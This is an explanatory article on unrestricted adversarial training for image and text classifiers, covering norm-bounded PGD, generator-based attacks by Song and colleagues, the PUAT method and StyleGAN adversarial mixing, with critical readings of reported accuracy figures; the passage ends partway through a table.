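# Unrestricted adversarial training: teaching models with generated images and rewritten text made to fool them

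## What counts as an unrestricted adversarial example

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model with inputs chosen because the model gets them wrong. Usually these are real photographs with changes too small to see. Unrestricted adversarial training drops the requirement that the changes be small. The inputs may be entirely computer-generated images, photographs with altered colours or textures, or reworded sentences, as long as people would still judge them correctly. Adversarial training began with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and later spread to models that handle text.

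An adversarial example is an input chosen or built so that a model gets it wrong although people judge it correctly. The classic method starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. The result looks the same to a person, but the classifier puts it in a different category.

### The norm-bounded case

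Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that turns the whole change into one number. The most common choice, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A norm-bounded adversarial example is a real input plus a change whose norm stays under a fixed limit, usually written ε. Digital images store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but papers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

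Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the training method its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image and y its correct label, both drawn from the data 𝒟. The model's adjustable parameters are θ, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The set 𝒮 contains every change δ the attacker may make, such as all those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. The attack is the inner maximum, which finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and training is the outer minimum, which adjusts θ to make that highest loss as small as possible.

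Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point inside the allowed set and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The update moves every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has moved past the limit back to it. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. When they trained networks at large limits on a one-step attack, which takes less computation, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

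The formula is appealing because it guarantees that if the loss is small for every change in 𝒮, no attack inside 𝒮 can succeed. The guarantee does not cover changes outside 𝒮, and Mądry and colleagues called for fuller notions of visual similarity than a norm.

### Two definitions

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the border. They write f for the classifier and o for an "oracle" that always returns the correct label; in practice the oracle is human judgement. The oracle works only on a set 𝒪 of images that look realistic to people, so a patch of static on which a classifier outputs "bus" does not count. With 𝒯 for a set of test images, their two definitions are:

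$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid \exists x'\in\mathcal{T},\ \|x-x'\|\le\epsilon \ \wedge\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

The first set, 𝒜ₚ, contains the norm-bounded examples. An image x belongs to it if x lies within ε of some test image x′ that the classifier labels correctly, x has the same correct label as x′, and the classifier gives x a different label. The second set, 𝒜ᵤ, contains the unrestricted examples and requires only the last condition, o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the correct label and f(x) is the classifier's. Every image in 𝒜ₚ meets this condition, so 𝒜ₚ is a subset of 𝒜ᵤ.

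Adding 0.2 to every pixel value in a photograph of a bus, on a 0 to 1 scale, makes the picture look overexposed, but it still plainly shows a bus. The ℓ∞ distance from the original is 0.2, more than six times the limit of 8/255. The change also far exceeds the usual limit of 0.5 under the other common norm, ℓ2, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the ℓ2 distance is about 11. If the classifier outputs "truck" for the brightened bus, the picture belongs to 𝒜ᵤ but not to the smaller set 𝒜ₚ, unless some other test image happens to lie close by. If the classifier still outputs "bus", the picture is not an adversarial example of either kind.

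Raising the norm's limit to 0.2 doesn't solve the problem, because the size of a pixel change is a poor guide to whether the object has changed. The larger set includes the brightening, but also every other change of the same size. A low-contrast photograph whose pixel values all lie between 0.3 and 0.7 could then become a uniform grey rectangle, which should have no label. Mądry and colleagues make the same point about limits above 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey.

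The wider definition includes ordinary mistakes, so an untouched photograph that the classifier gets wrong belongs to 𝒜ᵤ even when no attacker is involved. A training method is therefore adversarial only if it deliberately searches for such inputs.

The other consequence is that people have to check the labels. Near a test image, researchers can assume that the correct label stays the same, since a tiny change will not turn a bus into a truck. They can't assume this far from any test image. Song and colleagues, who found their examples by searching the internal codes of an image generator, had to pay people to confirm what the pictures showed. Part of the difficulty is in defining an adversarial change. Leike and colleagues (2018) remarked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that it was unclear how to do this rigorously in a general way.

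### The 2018 contest

Song and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that others were using the name "unrestricted adversarial examples" at the same time. That same year, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a public contest with a large prize pool, based on the wider threat model (the description of what an attacker may do). They criticised norm-bounded work because a defence against small changes to all the pixels gives no protection against an attacker who rotates the picture slightly.

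The contest used a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. People can decide the answer for almost any picture, and models of the time could already classify ordinary test images perfectly. Defenders would submit a model that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive the model's code and trained parameters and could submit any image. An attack would succeed if a panel of human judges agreed unanimously that the image showed one of the two objects and the model output the other, and a single success would break the defence. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required a correct answer on at least 80 per cent of a private set of clean images. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool.

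These rules define a narrower target than 𝒜ᵤ because they exclude pictures on which the judges disagree or the model abstains. Both exclusions make sense for a contest that tests whether a model can avoid confident errors altogether.

Before the main contest, Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. They expected it to attract many "uninteresting defenses", meaning models tuned to those three attacks that would fail against any other. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, later trained a model on the bird-or-bicycle images to withstand a list of alterations that included rotation, resizing and more than 17 common kinds of image corruption. This list is far broader than a norm limit, but it still covers only the kinds of alteration named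 in it.

### Three ways to make an example

*AI Alignment* (Ji et al., 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend, divides adversarial training into perturbation-based and unrestricted kinds. Unrestricted methods differ in what they start from and what they change.

Generation from scratch uses a generator, a model that turns random numbers, a label or a text prompt into an image or a sentence. The attacker steers it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Semantic editing changes a noticeable property of an existing input, such as colour, texture or lighting, without changing its category, as with the brightened bus. Syntactic editing changes the form of a text but keeps its meaning, for instance by turning "the dog bit the postman" into "the postman got a bite from the dog".

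Some methods fall into more than one group. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Some of their adversarial texts were machine paraphrases, which is syntactic editing, while others came from people who were free to write new passages from scratch.

Many of the image generators in this literature are generative adversarial networks (GANs), where "adversarial" refers to a competition between two networks during training. A generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator to make more realistic images. The classifier that an attacker wants to fool is not involved in this training. A GAN image is an adversarial example only if that classifier misclassifies it, and training a GAN does not by itself make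 any classifier harder to fool.

### The training loop

Whatever the source of the examples, the methods share one procedure:

1. Propose an input, by generating a new one or editing an old one.
2. Check that it fools the current model.
3. Fix its correct label.
4. Mix it with clean data, meaning ordinary training examples that nobody has tampered with.
5. Retrain the model on the mixture.
6. Repeat, because the retrained model has different weaknesses.

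The check in step 2 separates the method from plain augmentation, which adds altered or generated examples whether or not they fool the model. Plain augmentation is the natural control because it often helps a classifier too, and any gain that appears without the check does not come from adversarial selection.

Ziegler and colleagues followed the loop closely. Writers could submit a passage only if the classifier's injury score was below 0.05 and they believed the passage described an injury. Paid labellers then judged the passage, and the team trained the next classifier on all the data gathered so far. They ran three such rounds, each with a different style of attack.

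Other methods combine or skip some of the steps. PGD training searches for a high loss instead of explicitly checking for an error, keeps the original photograph's label, and replaces the clean images with the altered ones. In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) alter each photograph slightly to raise the loss, then rebuild it from a learned vocabulary of image patches. They also keep the original label, and their published algorithm doesn't check that the classifier gets the result wrong. The original label is reliable only if the edit leaves the object intact.

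### The accuracy cost, and a claim that it disappears

Papers on this subject often report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary test data, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs produced by a named attack. Robust accuracy means little without the attack's name, because a weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is.

Norm-bounded training raises robust accuracy and usually lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3 per cent and gave 45.8 per cent robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some such trade-off is unavoidable in a simple setting. However, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff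 Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the amount of labelled training data grows.

The gap in clean accuracy has not closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with published results for ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy for each of the four groups. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with a thousand.

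| Data and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points |

These gaps are estimates. For about half the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used one for a similar design. With exact matches only, the average gaps run from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Other people trained the ordinary models, so some of the difference may come from other differences in training. Still, only two comparisons favoured the adversarially trained model, each by less than half a point. Researchers continue to treat the trade-off as an open problem, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) tests its remedy against eleven competing methods.

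Ji and colleagues write that adding unrestricted adversarial examples, meaning syntactically or semantically modified ones, to the training data "surprisingly eliminates the negative effects on the model's non-adversarial performance". They cite Ziegler and colleagues and Mao and colleagues, who both report similar results. Ziegler and colleagues found that their injury classifier became harder to attack "without affecting in-distribution performance", meaning performance on ordinary story passages. Mao and colleagues report that their method raised a standard ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy from 76.13 to 76.52 per cent.

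These two results are thin support for so general a sentence, since one concerns a text filter for a single task, the other concerns photographs, and the two methods have little in common beyond the loop. Mao and colleagues were surprised that adversarial training tends to help language models even though it harms image classifiers. They attributed the difference to text being made of discrete symbols and did not mention lifting a norm limit. On their account, an edited photograph should do no harm if it stays close to the distribution of real images, but an unrestricted example need not stay close to it.

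## Images made from scratch by class-conditional generators

An attacker who makes a new picture needs to know its correct label. A class-conditional generator makes this possible because it draws a picture to match a given label, such as a 7 for the label "7". Song and colleagues built their attack on this idea and tried it on three collections with easy labels: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier sorts into female and male).

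### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues use an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which adds a classifier c to the usual generator and discriminator. The generator g turns a label y and a latent code z, a list of random numbers, into an image, and c predicts the image's label. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real and that c assigns to the requested class. After training, the same label with different codes produces the same digit in different handwriting. Song and colleagues trained the AC-GAN on both the training and test images because they assumed that an attacker could collect many images. They trained the target classifiers on the training images only.

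The attack leaves the generator fixed and changes only the code. To make a 3 that a classifier f labels as an 8, it runs as follows:

1. Set the source label to 3 and the target label to 8.
2. Draw a starting code z⁰ at random, each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Generate the image, compute a loss, and move the code z slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat this for 100 to 500 steps, depending on the experiment.
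4. If f now outputs 8, keep the image. If not, draw a new starting code and try again.

The loss is a weighted sum, ℒ = ℒ₀ + λ₁ℒ₁ + λ₂ℒ₂, with these terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c\big(y_{\text{source}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big)$$

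The term ℒ₀ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer, so it drives the attack.

The term ℒ₁ keeps the code near its starting point. Each of the m numbers in the code can move by up to ε without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the distance. This ε is a distance between codes and is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes. The penalty makes different starting codes lead to different pictures, whereas the search might otherwise produce the same picture for each class every time.

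The term ℒ₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier c becomes more confident in the source label, which should stop the search from changing f's prediction by drawing an actual 8. This works only if c and f make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues hypothesize that they do. They set λ₂ to zero in every MNIST attack, so their best-known results don't use this safeguard.

For an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do, ℒ₀ rewards confidence in whichever wrong label is closest to winning.

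A variant adds a little noise to the generated image:

$$g(z,\tau,y) = g(z,y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau)$$

Here τ is an array of the same shape as the image, and the search adjusts it together with z. Tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the noise changes each pixel by at most ε_attack, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two collections. The noise lets the attack reach images that the generator can't produce alone. The norm-bounded attack is a special case of this variant. If the generator is replaced with a lookup table that returns existing test images, and the choice of image is fixed, the attack searches only over small pixel changes, which is close to PGD.

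Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with a rough calculation. If the classifier's score responds almost linearly to the code, shifting each of the code's m numbers by ε in the most harmful direction changes the score by about ε times m, which can be large even when ε is small. They also argue that when the classifier's label differs from the class the generator was given, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier reduces many pixels to a few scores. They prove that a simplified random linear function has more stable output when it maps few inputs to many outputs, as a generator does. They believe something similar holds for real networks but have no proof.

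### Results against defended classifiers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for particular images, no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. Song and colleagues attacked two such defences on MNIST. The stronger, by Kolter and Wong, guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on at most 5.8 per cent of the images. For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong, and paid workers confirmed the intended label for 88.8 per cent of them. Workers confirmed 86.6 per cent of the images generated against the weaker defence, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which had a certified error rate of at most 35.0 per cent.

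The generated digits do not invalidate the certificate, which covers only images whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of a certified original. A newly generated digit falls outside that range, so the proof does not apply to it. Song and colleagues state explicitly that they used a different threat model and did not break the defence.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 5.8 per cent is the share of existing images that the classifier might get wrong after some small change. The search for new images keeps only those the classifier gets wrong, and the 88.8 per cent is the share of these that match the label given to the generator. It doesn't count starting codes from which the search found no such image.

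A norm-bounded attack can reach similar success rates if its limit is high enough. PGD needed limits of 0.31 and 0.2 against the two defences, and the resulting images were visibly altered. When workers saw one beside an ordinary MNIST digit, they picked out the altered image 92.9 per cent of the time for the weaker defence and 87.6 per cent for the stronger. For the generated digits, the rates were 76.8 and 78.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people could still tell most of the generated digits from real ones.

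Adversarial training did no better than certification. The best published norm-bounded attack succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time against the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, while workers confirmed 85.2 per cent of the generated digits aimed at the same network. Against adversarially trained classifiers for SVHN and CelebA, the corresponding rates for generated images were 84.2 and 91.1 per cent. Adding noise raised the SVHN rate to 91.6 per cent, lowered the CelebA rate to 86.7 per cent and made almost no difference on MNIST.

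Most of these images fool only the network they were made to attack. Song and colleagues took the digits that fooled the PGD-trained MNIST network, kept those whose labels people had confirmed, and tested other classifiers on them. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 95.1 per cent of them correctly. The two certified classifiers did worse, at 77.1 and 84.3 per cent, and the noisy versions generally fooled other classifiers more often. This is a reason to search for training images that fool the model being trained, and to search again as that model changes.

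### Training on the generated images

Song and colleagues used their images only to attack classifiers, not to train them. The supplement to *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, a 2021 paper by Poursaeed and colleagues, reports a training experiment with images from Song's attack. Poursaeed and colleagues were promoting a rival method, GAT, which uses a more advanced generator. They used the same classifier designs and the basic attack without noise, trained the classifiers on the resulting images, and measured accuracy before and after.

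| Accuracy | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, ordinary model | 99.5% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Clean images, after adversarial training | 98.2% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Attack images, ordinary model | 12.8% | 14.9% | 16.2% |
| Attack images, after adversarial training | 84.5% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

The training worked against the attack it was meant for, but clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Because the starting accuracy was so high, this was a large relative increase in errors. On MNIST, the error rate more than tripled, from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. It is also unclear from the supplement whether the attacker searched again after the training or reused images made against the old model, which would be a much easier test.

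Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the loss to the images being too different from real ones. They passed real faces, their own adversarial faces and those of Song and colleagues through VGG, a standard image-recognition network, and recorded the features it computed. They plotted these features with t-SNE, a technique that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep similar items together. Their adversarial faces overlapped with the real ones, while those of Song and colleagues formed more separate groups. On this account, the classifier does worse on ordinary pictures because it learns from pictures unlike any in the test set.

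This explanation is plausible and fits the workers' success at spotting generated digits, but there is little evidence for it. The plot covers only faces, although accuracy also fell on both digit datasets. Some of the separation may also reflect picture quality, because the real faces came from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, while Song and colleagues had used a generator designed for 64 by 64 pixel images.

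The experiment also lacks a control that trains on AC-GAN images not selected for fooling the classifier. If those images lowered clean accuracy just as much, the cause would be the generator rather than the adversarial search. Poursaeed and colleagues ran the comparison to show their own method's advantage, so they had little reason to look for the way of using their rival's images that would least reduce clean accuracy. I think the figures are good evidence that training on poor generated images can lower clean accuracy, but weak evidence that it necessarily does.

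### Training the generator and the classifier together

One way to narrow the gap between generated and real images is to keep improving the generator while the classifier trains. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called PUAT in *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*. They argue that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the classifier has to compromise between two separate distributions, one of natural images and one of adversarial images, and that it would not have to if the two coincided. They therefore require an unrestricted adversarial example to be a possible draw from the distribution of natural images of its class.

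PUAT trains four networks at once:

- The generator G turns a random code z and a label y into an image.
- The attacker A takes the same z and y and outputs an altered code, from which G makes the adversarial image G(A(z, y), y).
- The discriminator D receives an image with a label and scores whether the pair is genuine.
- The classifier C is the model that the whole procedure is meant to improve.

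Song and colleagues ran a separate search of up to 500 steps for each image. PUAT instead uses an attacker network that produces the altered code in one pass and continues to train as the classifier changes.

The classifier, C, also helps to train the discriminator, D. In an ordinary conditional GAN, the discriminator must judge both whether an image looks real and whether it matches its label, and these tasks can interfere with each other. PUAT therefore has C label unlabelled photographs, and D learns to distinguish the resulting image-label pairs from correctly labelled ones. Because the photographs are real, D can tell C's pairs apart only by their labels.

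Three losses tie the networks together. Here P is the true distribution of images and labels, P_G is the generator's distribution, and P_C is the distribution that results when C labels real images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{nat} = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log P_C(y\mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\|P_C(y\mid x)-P_{C'}(y\mid x)\|^2\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_C(y\mid G(A(z,y),y))\big]$$

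$$\mathcal{L}_{gan} = \mathbb{E}_{P}[D(x,y)]-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{P_G}[D(x,y)]-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{P_C}[D(x,y)]$$

The natural loss is low when C labels real photographs correctly and agrees with C′, a running average of its own earlier versions. The agreement term needs no labels, so it can use the unlabelled photographs. The adversarial loss is high when C gets the attacker's images wrong. The GAN loss is high when D gives genuine pairs better scores than it gives the other two kinds. The full objective is

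$$\min_{C,G}\;\max_{A,D}\;\big[\mathcal{L}_{nat}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{gan}\big]$$

so that A and D push the total up while C and G push it down. In this objective, D judges images made from randomly drawn codes, and no term keeps the attacker's code close to the one it started from, as ℒ₁ did for Song and colleagues. The realism of the adversarial images then depends on how well the generator copes with whatever codes the attacker chooses.

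### A shared optimum, in the ideal case

The word "provable" in the title refers mainly to a theorem that accuracy and robustness have the same best classifier. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they match. It has three steps:

1. Leaving out the agreement term, minimising the natural loss means minimising the KL divergence between P and P_C. The minimum is at P_C = P.
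2. Against the strongest attacker, minimising the adversarial loss means minimising the divergence between the attacker's images and P_C. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the divergence between P_G and P_C, and conclude that the minimum can be at P_C = P_G. They call the inequality obvious and give no derivation.
3. The GAN game settles where P is the average of P_G and P_C. Combined with either of the earlier results, this makes all three distributions equal, so one classifier minimises both losses.

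The theorem assumes that the generator draws only realistic images with correct labels, and that every such image has one clear label. The attacker then cannot fool a classifier that gets every realistic image right. This follows almost directly from defining adversarial examples as natural images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem describes a perfect classifier with unlimited data, and does not show that training will find it.

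Zhang and colleagues also offer bounds for finite data. These limit the total variation distance between the true distribution and the learned ones, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound for adversarial training includes the term

$$B=\Big(\tfrac12 b+\tfrac14\max_D\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{gan}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{8m}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{32n}}\Big)^{1/2}$$

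where m and n are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images, δ sets the allowed chance of failure, and b is 1 plus the largest value of log(P/P_GC), with P_GC the average of P_G and P_C. More data shrinks the two square roots inside the bracket. But b is at least 1 even when the distributions match perfectly, so B can never fall below the square root of one half, about 0.71. A guarantee that the distance is at most 0.71 or more, on a scale that ends at 1, is far too loose to establish that the distributions coincide. Whether PUAT avoids the trade-off on real data is a matter for experiment.

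### PUAT's measured accuracy

The table gives results from the revised version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in May 2024. The experiments simulate a shortage of labels. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 training photographs and removed the other 46,000 labels. Ordinary training used only the labelled photographs. Robust self-training (RST), by Carmon and colleagues, first labels the remaining photographs with a preliminary classifier and then applies norm-bounded adversarial training to all the photographs. The last two columns give accuracy under the attack of Song and colleagues. Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet32 are reduced versions of ImageNet, here cut down to ten classes each.

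| Data | Labelled / unlabelled | Clean: ordinary | Clean: RST | Clean: PUAT | Attack: RST | Attack: PUAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 / 46,000 | 80.21% | 71.80% | 83.02% | 89.01% | 92.55% |
| SVHN | 1,000 / 72,257 | 73.76% | 85.18% | 92.27% | 97.27% | 98.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 / 4,000 | 65.93% | 43.87% | 69.00% | 35.60% | 48.80% |
| ImageNet32 | 1,000 / 11,850 | 53.13% | 48.07% | 51.20% | 43.80% | 45.00% |
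| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 / 40,000 | 59.02% | 50.34% | 51.95% | 41.82% | 38.32% |

PUAT has the best clean accuracy of the adversarial methods on all five datasets. It is also more accurate than ordinary training on three of them, but it is less accurate by about 2 points on ImageNet32 and 7 on CIFAR-100, so the title's "without compromise" does not hold for those two. PUAT also had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on unlabelled photographs that the ordinary model never had. On SVHN these outnumber the labelled ones by 72 to 1, and RST, which uses them but no generated images, beats ordinary training by 11 points.

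The unlabelled photographs also help PUAT. On CIFAR-10, a version that Zhang and colleagues trained without them performed significantly worse than the full method.

Zhang and colleagues varied λ, the weight on the adversarial images, on CIFAR-10 to isolate the effect of those images. Clean and robust accuracy both rose as λ went from 0 to 10, then fell at 20. With λ at 0, clean test accuracy rose and then dropped during training, a sign of overfitting, whereas with λ at 10 it levelled off. This is the best evidence that the generated images contribute something. But the classifier is trained on generated images only through the adversarial loss, so setting λ to 0 removes them altogether. A run with the generator but no attacker would have separated the effect of choosing adversarial images from that of simply adding generated ones.

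The gains in robustness have several sources too. PUAT also trains on norm-bounded examples, through an extra loss term that Zhang and colleagues added to cover natural images that the generator misses. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model scored 50.71 per cent under the attack of Song and colleagues, RST 89.01 and PUAT 92.55. RST achieved most of PUAT's gain over the ordinary model without training on generated images. On CIFAR-100 it did better than PUAT, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training their kind of GAN on a hundred classes.

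The attack may have been weak in these tests. On CIFAR-10, both RST and PUAT scored higher on the generator's adversarial images than on untouched photographs, which suggests that those images were easy to classify. On SVHN, PUAT's accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong norm-bounded attacks, was 33.37 per cent, below RST's 43.74. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that PUAT beats the other adversarial methods on SVHN under every attack.

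## Changing the style and detail of generated images

Song and colleagues searched an AC-GAN's latent code, where any change could affect the whole picture. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a generator with separate controls for large shapes, small shapes, colours and random detail. An attacker can use these controls to try to recolour a bedroom without moving the bed, or rearrange a few hairs without changing the face.

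### Style and noise in StyleGAN

StyleGAN starts every picture from the same grid of learned numbers, which has four by four positions, and enlarges it in stages to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It has 18 layers, two for each of nine sizes. Inside each layer, the unfinished picture consists of many feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that record where a feature appears and how strongly.

The style variables control the strength of the features. A small network turns a random code of 512 numbers into a second code, also of 512 numbers, and each layer converts this second code into a scale a and a shift b for every feature map x:

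$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i)=a_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+b_i$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the map. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the strength that previous layers gave the feature, and the new scale and shift then reset it. Each style therefore affects one layer before the next style overrides it. The same scale and shift apply at every position, so they are suited to controlling properties of the whole picture, such as pose or lighting.

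The noise variables are random numbers that StyleGAN adds after each layer, a different one for each position. These numbers are independent of each other, so a generator that used them to set a pose would produce inconsistent pictures, which the discriminator would penalise. The generator therefore learns to use noise for details whose exact place doesn't matter, such as hairs, stubble, freckles and pores.

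Karras and colleagues showed what the styles do by combining the styles of some layers from one face with the remaining styles from another. The layers for the smallest sizes, up to 8 by 8, carried over pose, face shape, glasses and general hairstyle. The middle layers, up to 32 by 32, carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The remaining layers mainly changed the colours and fine texture. Karras and colleagues encouraged this separation by mixing two codes in most of the training images, but they did not specify which properties to separate. Nothing in the training guarantees that a label, such as whether a face is smiling, depends only on some of the layers.

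### Adversarial mixing

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, turned style mixing into a training method. They divide an image's code into a part z∥ that may affect the label and a part z⊥ that should not. In their experiments z⊥ is the fine styles. A photograph of one person can then take on the colouring of another and keep its label. Their training objective has the same form as the one for norm-bounded training, with a change of fine style in place of a change to the pixels:

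$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp\in\mathcal{Z}_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The function dec is the part of StyleGAN that turns styles into a picture. To solve the inner problem approximately, Gowal and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Find a code from which StyleGAN reproduces the training photograph. This happens once for each photograph, and their published code runs 2,000 optimisation steps to do it.
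2. Replace the fine styles with those of a random face.
3. Adjust the new fine styles for seven steps to raise the classifier's loss, keeping each number within 0.03 of where it started.
4. Repeat from step 2 with other random faces, up to five in all, and keep the picture with the highest loss.

Gowal and colleagues also ran the control that Poursaeed and colleagues left out when they tested Song's images. This control, random mixing, performs steps 1 and 2 and then trains on the resulting image, whether or not it is hard for the classifier. The table gives clean accuracy on CelebA faces for four yes-or-no attributes. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of three attributes because of their sensitive connotations.

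| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| Norm-bounded, limit 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| Random mixing | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| Adversarial mixing | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

Adversarial mixing beat ordinary training by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On the third attribute, random mixing accounted for nearly half of the gain. On the other three it gave little or none, so most of the gain came from choosing difficult pictures. Errors fell by 21 per cent for the smile detector and by about 30 per cent for the first attribute. Gowal and colleagues give one figure for each method, with no error bars, but adversarial mixing beat random mixing on all four attributes.

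The search also found that brighter skin and rosier cheeks tended to make the ordinary smile detector output "smiling". Gowal and colleagues suggest that such pictures look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often. A detector that relies on signs of flash will fail on a smiling person in dim light, and training on recoloured faces discourages it from relying on them.

The gain under attack was much larger. Gowal and colleagues searched for a fine style that would make each test face fool the smile detector, with ten random starts per face. The ordinary detector kept 18.6 per cent accuracy, random mixing raised this to 23.5 and adversarial mixing to 74.6. Norm-bounded training reached 60.9 per cent without using any recoloured faces. It also raised clean accuracy by almost a percentage point, although Gowal and colleagues state that it consistently lowers clean accuracy.

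The method is sound only if the fine styles do not affect the label. Readers cannot check this for three of the four attributes because their names are hidden. The search can add make-up to a face or change its skin tone, which does not affect whether the face is smiling but would matter for some of CelebA's other attributes.

### Where random mixing did better

Gowal and colleagues also built a coloured version of MNIST. In the training images each digit tends to have its own colour, while the test digits have random colours, so a classifier that relies on colour will fail. In the hardest variant they used only red, green and blue and a simple linear classifier, and they varied how often red digits appeared in the generator's training data.

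| Digits used to train the generator | Random mixing | Adversarial mixing |
|---|---|---|
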